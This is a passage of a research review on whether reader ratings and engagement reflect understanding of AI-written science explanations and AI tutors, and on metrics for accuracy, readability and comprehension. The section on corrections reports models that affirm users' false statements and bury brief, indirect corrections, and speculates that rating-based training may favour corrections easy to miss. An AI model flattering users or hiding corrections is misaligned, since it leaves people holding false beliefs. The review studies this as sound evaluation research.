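These experiments used texts written by people. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, tested whether readers can judge how well they understand summaries written by a model. They took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had plain-language summaries written by people and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each, using a different prompt for each summary. Four prompts each stressed a different quality, such as simplicity or faithfulness, one asked for all four, and one asked for none in particular.

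The readers were 150 American adults without medical training. For each summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found. They also rated the summary for simplicity and coherence, wrote down what they remembered, and then compared the summary with the original abstract.

Readers rated the human and model summaries about the same. The one significant difference was that they thought the GPT-4 summaries written to be informative gave less of the background they needed. But they answered significantly more of the multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries, even though they could look back at the text in both cases. Free recall did not differ significantly.

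Standard readability formulas were misleading too, because they scored every type of model summary as easier than the human ones. The summaries that GPT-4 wrote to be simple received the lowest simplicity ratings. Guo and colleagues could not say why the human summaries were easier to understand. Those summaries were shorter, which may have helped.

The readers' ratings had some predictive value. In the third of the data that passed the strictest quality checks, each increase of one standard deviation in a rating was associated with 4 to 5 percentage points more correct answers, or about one extra correct answer for every seven or eight summaries read. The link was strongest for ratings of faithfulness, which readers gave with the original abstract in front of them. Self-assessed expertise was a worse guide, since readers who called themselves experts on a topic got the fewest answers right.

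GPT-4 is now an old model, and model-written text doesn't always lower comprehension. In a much larger trial by Google, people answered more questions correctly after a model had simplified the text. But Guo and colleagues show that when comprehension did fall, readers' ratings barely reflected it.

### Higher scores and higher ratings that did not match

The human study in *ReLay*, from May 2026, had a more encouraging result, but the link between ratings and understanding was no stronger. It used Cochrane reviews on common health topics and compared expert-written summaries with ones that GPT-5.2 personalised to each reader.

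Of 128 eligible people, 83 finished the first stage, 68 the second and 50 the third. Those 50 lay readers each read six summaries, giving 300 reader-summary pairs. The first three were the experts' summaries. For the other three, the reader first asked a chatbot at least three questions about the review, and GPT-5.2 used the conversation to write a new summary from the abstract. Medical annotators had chosen the comprehension questions, which asked readers to select every correct option.

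Average comprehension rose from 9.03 with the experts' summaries to 9.83 with the personalised ones, a gain of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 readers, 27 did better with the personalised summaries, 13 did worse and 10 did the same. Most of those 13 lost a single point. In some of the five larger losses, the conversation seemed to have introduced speculation or distracted the reader from the main finding.

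Readers rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine scales, by 0.17 to 0.45 points out of 5. The biggest gain was in how well they explained unfamiliar ideas. Readers also thought the summaries were more faithful to the research (4.28 against 4.05).

Yet readers who gave higher ratings did not understand more. No correlation between ratings and comprehension was larger than 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 50 people, a measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.20 to 0.35. Many readers also got perfect scores on the personalised summaries, which makes a relationship harder to detect. The result is consistent with the weak link that Guo and colleagues found and makes a strong one unlikely.

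The gain in comprehension is hard to attribute to personalisation. Participants always read the experts' summaries first, so practice may have helped, although scores showed no steady rise within either set of three. The personalised summaries also differed from the experts' in length, style and author. Participants had already discussed the review with a chatbot before reading them, and asking three questions about a study would probably improve someone's quiz score whatever they read next. The researchers would have needed a comparison group who had the same conversation and then read a standard summary by the same model to isolate the effect of personalisation.

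### The cost of writing for one reader

*ReLay* also tested how personalising summaries affects their accuracy. Five models summarised the reviews with and without a profile of the reader, which covered things like education, health knowledge and use of AI. GPT-5.2 then scored the summaries for faithfulness, meaning whether the abstract supported the claims that simplified it, and factuality, meaning whether five extracts from the medical literature supported the explanations a model had added.

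| Score out of 1 | Factuality, no profile | Factuality, with profile | Faithfulness, no profile | Faithfulness, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.642 | 0.509 | 0.976 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4o | 0.671 | 0.515 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| MedGemma | 0.606 | 0.505 | 0.964 | 0.935 |
| Mistral | 0.628 | 0.550 | 0.943 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3 | 0.596 | 0.456 | 0.919 | 0.865 |

Both scores fell in all five models, but factuality fell much further. The models still reported the studies fairly well, and most of the drop in factuality came from the background they added to suit the reader. GPT-5.2's summaries became more relevant, covering 56% of what readers had asked about, up from 43%. Mistral and Qwen3 became less factual without answering any more of the readers' questions.

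A factuality score of 0.509 does not mean that half of the explanations were false. Five extracts can't cover everything, and an unusual explanation written for one reader, even a true one, is less likely to appear in them than a textbook definition. These gaps may account for part of the drop, and errors by the scoring model for another part.

The models wrote these summaries separately from the ones the 50 people read, so nobody asked readers whether they noticed the unsupported additions. Readers would have had little information to help them spot the additions.

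### Details that readers do not miss

Readers can also prefer a text that has lost something important, because they don't know it is missing. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o-mini simplify summaries of papers on language technology. People with backgrounds in other sciences or in engineering compared each simplified version with the original. They found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons and simpler in 70.

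Some of these versions were less precise than the originals. One original described a cut-off as an "arbitrary threshold", meaning that nothing special justified it. The model changed this to "a chosen limit", which loses that meaning. Another original reported a score of 86.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The model changed this to "an accuracy of 86.6%", but accuracy is a different measure.

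Im and Färber give examples of lost precision but don't count them, and they didn't test comprehension. Not every loss matters. Their experts changed the model's "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon", though the model's phrase is surely better for a layperson. The missing warning about the cut-off is more serious, because it could change how much a reader trusts the result.

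Readers may skip a limitation even when a summary includes it. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with about 200 people each, using summaries at three levels of difficulty. Readers who knew little about a topic generally had the best experience with the simplest version. Those who knew more skipped more of its sections, most often the one on the study's limitations, but found it just as engaging as the harder versions. A developer looking only at engagement ratings would not have known that anyone had missed the limitations.

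### Corrections that readers miss

A reply can contain the truth and still leave the reader with a false belief. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied what happens when a user mentions something false while asking for something else. In a typical prompt, a student preparing for an exam repeats a false statement and asks for search terms or resources about it.

Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, challenged the false statement in 65% of their replies to such requests. Many of these challenges were indirect, such as saying that a claim "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29% of all replies, the model both challenged the statement and praised or confirmed it, usually starting with the praise. The replies averaged 47 lines, and the challenge took up only two or three of them.

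The researchers then showed replies of this kind to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply to each. To make the task realistic, they also asked participants to pick three search terms from each reply. The table shows how often English and German speakers rated the false statements somewhat or very inaccurate after reading the reply.

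| | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| The model corrected the statement indirectly | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| The model said outright that it was wrong | 46.7% | 43.8% |

After an indirect correction, people failed to identify a false statement as false in more than 70% of their ratings. Plain corrections worked better but still failed more than half the time. In both languages, only plain corrections reliably changed people's beliefs in the right direction. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that combined affirmation with an indirect correction did so, which nobody had predicted. The Chinese speakers were also better educated, so language may not explain the difference.

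The statements came from difficult academic tests, and the participants were paid to complete a task, not studying for an exam. A student with more at stake might read more carefully, or might hurry and copy out the search terms. Either way, the results cast doubt on sycophancy tests that credit a model whenever its reply contains a correction, because a model could pass while most of its readers went on believing the false statement.

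They also suggest how training on ratings could make matters worse. Someone who has just learned that they were wrong may give a lower rating than someone who didn't notice the correction. If so, training would favour corrections that are easy to miss. The study did not measure how much people liked the replies, so this is a guess.

### What a rating can measure

Ratings are good evidence of how a text felt to read. Readers can report that it was hard to follow, left a term unexplained or bored them, which is useful to a developer who wants people to finish an explanation. Complaints may be more informative than praise, since Scharrer's students often mentioned that a text was difficult but seldom noticed that an easy one had influenced them.

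As a measure of understanding, a single rating is very weak. If ratings and test scores both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, then the higher-rated of two summaries is also the better understood with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.08, the largest correlation in the ReLay study, this gives about 53%, barely better than chance. For r = 0.35, the top of the plausible range, it gives 61%. Both figures are rough because the study compared readers with one another, while a developer would compare summaries.

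A weak signal can be useful if its errors are random, because they cancel out over thousands of ratings. This may be why average ratings in the ReLay study were higher for the summaries that readers understood better, even though individual ratings were only weakly related to understanding. But some errors are systematic. If most readers are a little too impressed by brain scans or smooth wording, collecting more ratings will only measure that preference more precisely, and the model will learn it more thoroughly.

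Ratings are weakest as a measure of accuracy, because readers can't penalise an error or omission they don't know about. Asking readers to rate accuracy directly doesn't solve this, since without the original paper they can judge only whether the explanation sounds accurate.

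## Do AI tutors that hold attention teach more?

Most of the experiments on texts couldn't test whether engaging explanations teach more by getting people to spend longer on them. Trials of AI tutors come closer to testing this because they last from an hour to a term, students decide how hard to work, and the software logs every message and answer.

The trials show that AI tutors can raise test scores, but it is much harder to establish that the tutors that held attention best also taught the most.

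### Twelve AI tutors and an entrance exam

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,383 people practising for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Each person took a 27-question test in mathematics or verbal reasoning, then a second test with new questions. For an hour between the tests, some chatted by text with an AI tutor, some had a video call with an expert human tutor, and a control group watched unrelated educational videos.

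Scores rose by 14.9 percentage points with the human tutors and by 12.1 to 16.0 points with the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects. The control group gained 7.8 points, perhaps because everyone had reviewed their mistakes on the first test. Overall, people taught by AI tutors outperformed the control group by 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), or between one and a half and two extra correct answers.

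The researchers compared AI with human tutors using an equivalence test. An ordinary test may find no difference simply because it had too few participants. An equivalence test checks whether the whole confidence interval falls within the largest difference the researchers are willing to ignore, here a quarter of a standard deviation (4.1 points). The AI tutors were 0.6 points behind the human tutors, with a 90% interval from 2.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead, so the result met the test's criterion for equivalence.

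They also passed in mathematics alone, but not in verbal reasoning, where they were 2.2 points behind and the interval extended past the limit. The human comparison group included only 140 sessions and nine tutors per subject, and a simpler check that ignored starting scores did not establish equivalence in either subject. The evidence for an advantage over the control group is stronger. But no group practised GRE questions without a tutor, so part of that advantage may come from the hour of practice itself. Handshake AI, the company behind StudentBench, funded the study.

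### What faster replies were worth

The AI tutors' typical reply time ranged from 1.9 to 31 seconds, and students generally sent more messages to the faster ones. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the slower of any two tutors always received fewer messages. This is partly because, in a session of fixed length, a student who waits half a minute for each reply has less time to write, however interested they are.

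Northcutt and colleagues then looked for a path from faster replies to learning in 1,137 mathematics sessions, allowing for the student's starting score, the tutor and the version of the test. They found three links:

- Replies that took 10 seconds longer went with 5.19 fewer student messages.
- Ten more messages went with 0.52 more practice problems solved at the first attempt.
- Ten more problems solved went with a gain 5.62 points larger.

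None of the links is likely to be chance, though none appeared in verbal reasoning. Multiplying them gives the benefit of replies that arrive 10 seconds sooner:

5.19 messages × 0.052 problems per message × 0.562 points per problem ≈ 0.15 points

Even if every link were causal, the effect would be about one extra correct answer for every 24 students. Only the link between solving problems and learning is large, and it may exist because students who grasp a method quickly both solve more practice problems and do better on the final test.

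The comparison between tutors also gives little support for judging a tutor by its message count. Students wrote much more to some of the 12 tutors than to others, but the differences in learning between tutors were no larger than chance would produce. GPT-5.5 Pro, the slowest, had the second-highest gain (15.7 points), while GPT-5.4 mini, the fastest, had one of the lower gains (13.0).

GPT-5.4 mini also had the most disputed answers, with students disagreeing with its answer to about 11% of the mathematics problems they attempted. Some of those students were surely wrong, but the count of problems "solved" relies on the tutor's own answer key, so a student could get credit for matching a mistake in that key.

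### Eighteen hundredths of a mark

Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, ran trials in biology, chemistry and physics with English pupils preparing for GCSEs, the exams most of them take at 16. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to revise the same topic with either Medly, a commercial AI tutor, or any other resources they liked. Both groups were meant to spend about 30 minutes a week on it for four weeks.

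On a test marked out of 35, the Medly group averaged 13.95 and the control group 11.39, after adjustment for earlier scores. The difference of 2.56 marks is an effect size of g = 0.33 (interval 0.18 to 0.48). Random assignment makes this a fair estimate of the effect of being offered Medly, with some reservations. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 30.7% did not take the last one, and more dropped out of the control group. Teachers checked the AI's marking, but the tests had no independent marker who was unaware of which pupils had used Medly. Medly also paid for the evaluation.

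Within the Medly group, each extra question a pupil answered was associated with 0.18 more marks (interval 0.13 to 0.22). If this link were causal, answering 14 extra questions would raise a pupil's marks by as much as the entire effect of the trial. A company could easily conclude that it should get pupils to answer more questions by any means available.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody randomly assigned the number of questions each pupil answered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups of pupils start with the same score. The keen pupils answer 30 questions on Medly, reread their notes at home and score 16. The others answer 10, do nothing else and score 12.4. The difference is 3.6 marks over 20 questions, or 0.18 marks per question, even if the pupils learned nothing from Medly's questions. Pupils who find the topic easy may also get through more questions in half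 an hour, and pupils with a working laptop may answer more than those struggling to log in on a phone.

Adjusting for earlier scores removes only the differences that those scores capture. Harrison and colleagues therefore treat the 0.18 as an association. They do the same with the original evaluation's finding that Medly's apparent effect grew when the analysis kept only Medly users who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions. Each higher threshold leaves a keener group to compare with the whole control group.

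Heavy and light users of an AI tutor can be very different people. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) reports that 39% of 11,406 students with access to an AI tutor never used it. The median user had five conversations, but a quarter of users had 19 or more. Students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were 20 percentage points less likely to try the tutor than other students.

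Researchers can estimate the effect of use by randomising something that changes it, such as a reminder. Then

effect per question = difference in marks ÷ difference in questions answered

where both differences are between pupils who received the reminder and pupils who did not. If reminded pupils answered 8 more questions and scored 0.4 marks higher, each question would be worth 0.05 marks. The calculation works only if the reminder affects marks solely through those questions, and it would fail if the reminder also sent pupils back to their notes.

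*How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) applies the same logic to conversations with an AI system that students used to prepare for class. It compares students' assigned use with their actual use to estimate the effect of a conversation of at least ten minutes. But the outcomes in that analysis were students' own reports of outcomes such as learning and motivation, not test scores.

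*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a trial in which fitting the order of problems to each student improved exam results. Time on the platform and the number of attempts appeared to account for part of the gain. The researchers do not claim that this effort caused the gain, because they randomised only the order of problems.

### When pupils run out of patience

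Getting pupils to think harder can also drive them away. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat with LearnLM, a model fine-tuned for teaching. A human tutor checked each LearnLM message and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it.

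| Pupils answering correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat the hints by 26 percentage points on the question the pupil had just discussed, but by less than 5 on the next topic. Pupils' success while they have help therefore greatly overstates what they can apply to later topics. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The result also reflects the combined work of LearnLM and its supervisors.

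The supervisors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. They praised its Socratic style of guiding pupils with questions instead of giving answers, but all five tutors interviewed said it could go on too long. One recalled pupils who got frustrated and "lost complete interest in the question". Another said that when LearnLM asked a pupil who had already found the answer to explain it, the pupil replied, "Can I go now?" Of the tutors' edits, 44.3% (about one draft in nine) adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating pupils. A further 19.5% changed the tone, for example where a tutor thought the emojis seemed fake.

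Five drafts, or about one in 700, contained a factual error. That count comes from a review of the drafts that tutors had changed, so it leaves out any error a tutor approved without noticing. LearnLM also had an easier task than a chatbot that takes questions on any science topic, because the platform supplied the problem, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Still, there was no sign in the trial that an AI tutor has to be less accurate to keep pupils working. The supervising tutors mostly changed LearnLM's tone and how long it kept asking questions.

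### Working on the subject or enjoying the tutor

"Engagement" covers two kinds of behaviour in these studies. Learners engage with the subject when they attempt problems, ask about the material or revise an answer, and with the tutor when they chat, come back or give it a good rating. A simple message count combines the two, so asking a chatbot whether the walkers in the insomnia trial also slept longer counts the same as telling it "you're so much nicer than my doctor".

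Only engagement with the subject has a consistent link to learning, and that link is mostly correlational. It appears in the GCSE trials and in the mathematics half of StudentBench. None of the trials randomised how much students practised and then tested what they had learned.

Students also have to do the practice themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam scores but no reported gain either. Correct answers during practice may therefore mainly reflect how much help the tutor gave.

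Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, tried to get closer to measuring thinking by checking whether students used the feedback they received. They analysed 10,235 code submissions from a programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. After each failed submission, an AI tutor gave written feedback. A model then compared the student's next version with each sentence of that feedback and judged whether the student had acted on it and, if so, whether the change was correct.

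Students using an AI tutor prompted to look for common misconceptions acted on a larger share of its feedback than students using an earlier version, by 9 to 21 percentage points depending on the assignment. They applied the feedback correctly clearly more often on only two of the five assignments, and slightly less often on another. The two versions were used a year apart by different students, so the comparison wasn't randomised.

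As a measure of learning, use of feedback has the same weakness as correct practice. When the misconception tutor gave away the answer, students correctly applied 79% of the feedback they used, compared with 53% when it didn't. Niousha and colleagues suspect that students were copying. The study shows that a tutor can change what students do next, but the researchers did not measure learning, so it doesn't show whether students remember any of it.

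Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, scored 656 conversations between an AI tutor and 359 Dutch high-school students on 14 yes-or-no features. They weighted each feature by its correlation with experts' ratings of 138 conversations. These are the weights for some of the things students did:

| What the student did | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reflected on a mistake or later corrected it | 0.44 |
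| Gave mostly correct answers | 0.39 |
| Answered at least two of the tutor's questions | 0.37 |
| Expressed thanks or other positive feelings at least twice | 0.01 |
| Asked at least two questions on the topic | −0.02 |
| Showed curiosity beyond the task | −0.16 |

The experts gave credit for attempting and revising, and almost none for friendliness. The figures for questions and curiosity make it harder to treat asking questions as a sign of learning. Students who ask a lot may often be confused, or the experts may have been looking for progress on the assigned task.

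When the researchers compared sessions by the same student, students got 76% of answers right in exercises later that day after higher-scoring sessions, and 70% after lower-scoring ones. With only 56 observations, the difference was not significant (the paper gives the p-value as 0.28 in one place and 0.37 in another). Even a larger sample wouldn't show whether the tutor caused the difference, because a student who already knows a topic will answer well both in the chat and in the exercises, whatever the tutor does.

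Chang and colleagues also count shorter conversations as a success. Among the longer exchanges, their adaptive system needed about three fewer turns than the standard one, and they describe this as more efficient. In StudentBench, more messages were a sign of engagement. Both readings are reasonable, but a developer who rewards message count has to assume that only the second is right.

### Learning more without liking it more

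The evidence that engagement with the tutor improves learning is weaker still, and some findings suggest the opposite. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026), programming students with a Socratic tutor were learning more by the final session than students whose tutor helped them improve their prompts. But they rated their tutor less favourably, so choosing between the two tutors by student ratings would have meant picking the one that taught less.

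*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that learning can rise without more visible engagement. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including practice tutors and role-play exercises, and the researchers randomly chose which classes used them immediately and which waited a term. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.59). Engagement changed by −0.07 and course satisfaction by −0.11, both within the range of chance.

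The engagement measure was crude. It used whatever each class recorded, such as attendance, homework completion or time in the course software, so it could have missed students thinking harder in the same number of hours. The interval is also consistent with a rise in engagement of up to 0.20. Still, a developer who tracked only attendance and course ratings would have concluded that the tools had no effect.

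Experienced teachers' opinions of which tutor is more engaging aren't a reliable guide to which one teaches more. In Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues' *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), 35 people with teaching experience compared the openings of conversations led by human and AI tutors without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI tutor for empathy, conciseness and step-by-step support, but its lead on engagement could have been due to chance. They found it more engaging than the human when it built on the steps the student had got right, and less engaging when it ignored those steps and started again. A language model played the student, so these judgements can't show whether anyone learned.

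Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with an exam to pass, a course to finish or a fee to collect, and most of it covers short periods. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, found especially little evidence on whether students remember what they learned or can use it elsewhere. Someone who is just curious about evening walks has less reason than a GCSE pupil to put up with a string of questions from a chatbot. Enjoying the conversation may matter more for them than these trials suggest, because it may determine whether they send a second message.

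## How can accuracy, interest and learning be measured together?

Researchers have to measure accuracy, interest and learning on the same texts to find out whether a livelier explanation is worth its errors. No single test covers all three, and every current test has a flaw that can make a bad explanation look good.

### Support and coverage

The usual way to score accuracy is to split both the source and the explanation into single claims and compare them. This gives two fractions:

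support = claims that the source supports / claims that the explanation makes

coverage = key source points that the explanation conveys / key points in the source

Suppose a chatbot writes: "In a 12-week trial, people over 60 with insomnia took evening walks. They fell asleep sooner than people who didn't walk, and their memory improved."

| Claim in the explanation | Does the trial support it? |
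|---|---|
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | Yes |
| The participants were over 60 and had insomnia | Yes |
| One group took evening walks | Yes |
| The walkers fell asleep sooner than the others | Yes |
| The walkers' memory improved | No |

The trial supports four of the five claims, so support is 4/5 = 0.80. For coverage, suppose an expert lists five key points: the participants, the length of the trial, the random assignment to walking, the finding that walkers fell asleep sooner, and the average difference of 7 minutes. The explanation leaves out the random assignment and the average difference, so coverage is 3/5 = 0.60.

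Both scores depend on choices somebody makes before counting. If the expert hadn't thought the length of the trial important, coverage would be 2/4 = 0.50. Researchers should therefore write the list of key points before they see any explanations.

They also need a rule for what counts as a match. *AFCS* (2026), which concerns synthetic text for training models on facts, counts a fact as covered only if the text gives its exact value. By that rule, "about 7 minutes" fails to convey "7 minutes". The rule may suit training data, but it would penalise a lay explanation for using plain language. For laypeople, it makes more sense to count a point as conveyed if a reader would draw the same conclusion from it.

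*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of scoring to compare AI systems' answers to health questions with the conclusions of Cochrane reviews. Doctors took an average of six minutes to check each claim. Two doctors agreed on 69% of the labels for support and 83% of those for coverage. A model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other.

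The researchers also scored the reviews' own conclusions as if a model had written them. These conclusions received a combined score for support and coverage of 0.95 instead of the maximum of 1, so small differences near the top of the scale mean little. Longer answers generally had higher coverage and lower support, which is a good reason to report both and to compare explanations of similar length.

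### A high score can hide a serious error

Suppose the chatbot had instead correctly said that the trial didn't measure memory, but wrongly said that it lasted 10 weeks. Support would still be 4/5 = 0.80, although believing the mistake would harm hardly anyone. Padding the original answer with five true but trivial claims would raise its support to 9/10 = 0.90, even though it would still include the unsupported claim that memory improved.

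Jung and colleagues tried to deal with serious errors by labelling each claim as supported, not supported or contradicted, and then calculating

support score = share supported × (1 − share contradicted)

This doesn't help here. The trial never measured memory, so it doesn't contradict the harmful claim that memory improved, and the score stays at 0.80. It does contradict the harmless mistake, "10 weeks", which lowers the score to 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

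A clearer figure is the share of explanations with at least one serious error. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, had the best support score (0.58) of the three consumer services that Jung and colleagues tested, yet 50.8% of its answers contained at least one claim that contradicted the review. Another option is to give serious errors more weight, as Google did in work described in the next section.

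### Scope, certainty and cause

Most distortions in lay explanations change the strength of a claim, which a yes-or-no label captures poorly. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) separates changes in causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism.

The first three make good separate checks. For the walking trial, a checker would ask whether the explanation applies the result to people under 60, whether it sounds more certain than the evidence allows, and whether it makes a causal claim that the study design can't support. This trial can support such a claim because the walkers were chosen at random. Sensationalism belongs with interest, because its signs include informal language and a check for it could mark down the lively but true account of the trial.

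The certainty check should also catch excessive caution. *CalBrief* (2026) tested a system designed to match the strength of scientific takeaways to the evidence, but the system consistently understated the takeaways. The same models did better when asked directly.

In the method of Singha Roy and colleagues, whose figures on overstated reports appeared earlier, one model searches the cited documents for evidence that supports a claim, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then receives both sets of evidence, grouped by topic, and scores the claim from 1 to 5.

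The sceptical search is useful because a claim can be too strong even when each of its parts has support. One trial might show that walks help people fall asleep, and another that dim lights do, but neither would show that doing both helps twice as much. The scores are rough, though. Two human annotators gave the same score to only 58% of claims, but were within one point of each other on 96%.

Checking an explanation against the abstract isn't always enough, because researchers overstate their own results too. *RIGOURATE* retrieves evidence from the body of the paper and scores each claim against it.

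Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, faced a harder problem, because they had models write about 2,500 scientific concepts from memory. They compared seven models fine-tuned on scientific papers with the general models they came from. Finding no ready-made measure of overclaiming, they used two substitutes:

- **Certainty of wording**, which an existing tool scores from 1 to 6 for each sentence. UMSI, the University of Michigan School of Information, explains that words such as "suggest" and "might" signal uncertainty, while precise numbers signal certainty.
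- **Internal confidence**, which is the average probability (on a logarithmic scale) that the model gave to each piece of text as it wrote.

Overall, the science models' answers sounded slightly surer than the general models' (a median of 4.87 against 4.84), but their internal confidence was lower. Abu Ahmad and colleagues see this as a sign of overclaiming. By average score, however, only three of the seven science models had both surer-sounding answers and lower internal confidence than the model they came from.

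Neither substitute compares a claim with evidence. "Smoking causes lung cancer" sounds certain, and the evidence justifies that certainty. The study found no correlation between confident wording and factual accuracy, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that either substitute measures overclaiming. When an explanation has a source, comparing it with that source is the better method.

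Checking claims that have no single source is even harder. The better of the two automatic fact-checkers in the study agreed with people on 69% of claims, and the people agreed with one another on only 72%.

### Telling a story from an invention

Stories and analogies are meant to include material that isn't in the source paper, so a strict comparison with the paper will mark that material as an error. Argese, Lisena and Troncy designed StoryScore for this problem in *Hallucination or Creativity* (2026). It rates an AI-written story about a scientific paper from 0 to 1, using a weighted sum of six parts.

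| Part | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Context recall | 0.3 | Share of the paper's distinct words that appear in the story |
| BERTScore | 0.2 | Similarity of meaning between the story and the paper |
| Prompt cleanliness | 0.2 | Absence of leftover instructions to the model |
| Title coverage | 0.1 | Match with the planned section titles |
| No redundancy | 0.1 | Absence of repeated phrases |
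| No hallucination | 0.1 | Share of the people and organisations named in the story that the paper also names |

Only the last part checks for invented material, and it checks just names. A story about the walking trial would lose marks on this part for mentioning Charles Dickens, even in a true anecdote, but not for adding the claim that walking sharpens the memory. Context recall also penalizes plain language, since a story that says "trouble sleeping" where the paper says "insomnia" shares fewer words with the paper.

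Argese and colleagues settled for checking names because the alternatives did worse. This leaves most of a story's content unchecked, which is the main reason StoryScore doesn't penalise storytelling. One of the alternatives, a detector, kept flagging explanatory metaphors. A small model acting as judge missed invented affiliations and reported errors that weren't there, while GPT-5.1 was closer to human judgement but flagged harmless background. Another detector flagged a story's fair comparison of a system called HERMES to the messenger god, but missed a real error in the same story, where the model had expanded "FM" as "flash memory" instead of "foundation models".

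A single combined score can also hide which qualities improved and which got worse. In a test on 76 stories, fine-tuning the story-writing model raised its average StoryScore from 0.56 to 0.79. Nearly nine-tenths of that gain came from removing leftover instructions, while the score for avoiding invented names fell slightly, from 0.957 to 0.925. Argese and colleagues haven't yet compared StoryScore with people's judgements. Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) found in *Sci2Pol* that BERTScore failed to capture the quality of policy briefs based on scientific papers.

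A checker could instead write down what they think readers would conclude from an analogy and compare that with the paper, though the readers' conclusion would still be a guess until somebody asked them.

### Readability formulas

Researchers often measure ease of reading with a formula, most commonly the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of American schooling a text requires:

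grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

"An evening walk cures insomnia and sharpens your memory" has 9 words and 16 syllables, which puts it at grade 9. The simplified but true account from the start of this report has 25 words and about 42 syllables, which puts it at grade 14. A developer who rewarded low grades would favour the false version.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 summaries of scientific papers were to read. Five language models also rated the summaries.

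| Method | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.16 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, the best language model | 0.56 |

Readability formulas can give misleading scores for science writing, and they don't measure whether a writer has explained a term. A children's summary about generating wind power from artificial leaves scored at graduate level (16.5), perhaps because of long words such as "electricity". A medical abstract full of abbreviations such as "GCDC", which it spelled out but didn't otherwise explain, scored at grade 10, probably because abbreviations count as short words.

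Cachola and colleagues recommend dropping Flesch-Kincaid for plain-language summaries and using Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau alongside language models. The ranking is uncertain because it is based on only 60 summaries from 10 papers, and the table shows the models' results with the best of three prompts. The low correlations also weaken Lyu and Ke's finding that models' one-sentence summaries were harder to read than the abstracts, because that finding relied on similar formulas. Even a perfect measure of reading ease would only predict how easy a text feels, which is a poor guide to whether readers have understood it.

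### What readers learned

A comprehension test can measure several things, depending on when readers take it and what it asks.

| Type of question | Example for the walking trial | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Text in view | How much sooner did the walkers fall asleep? | Whether readers can find and interpret the answer |
| Text removed | The same question | Whether they remember it |
| Delayed | The same question a week later | Whether it lasted |
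| Transfer | Does the trial show that walks would help a 25-year-old who sleeps well? | Whether they can apply it to a new case |
| False belief | What did the trial find about memory? | Whether the explanation misled them |

Each type of test has a weakness. If readers can see the text, they can copy a phrase without understanding it. If they can't, a low score may reflect poor memory rather than a poor explanation. Delayed tests lose participants, and those who return may be the most interested. Transfer questions are hard to write and favour people who are already good at reasoning. Readers can also guess some answers, so one group should take the test without reading anything.

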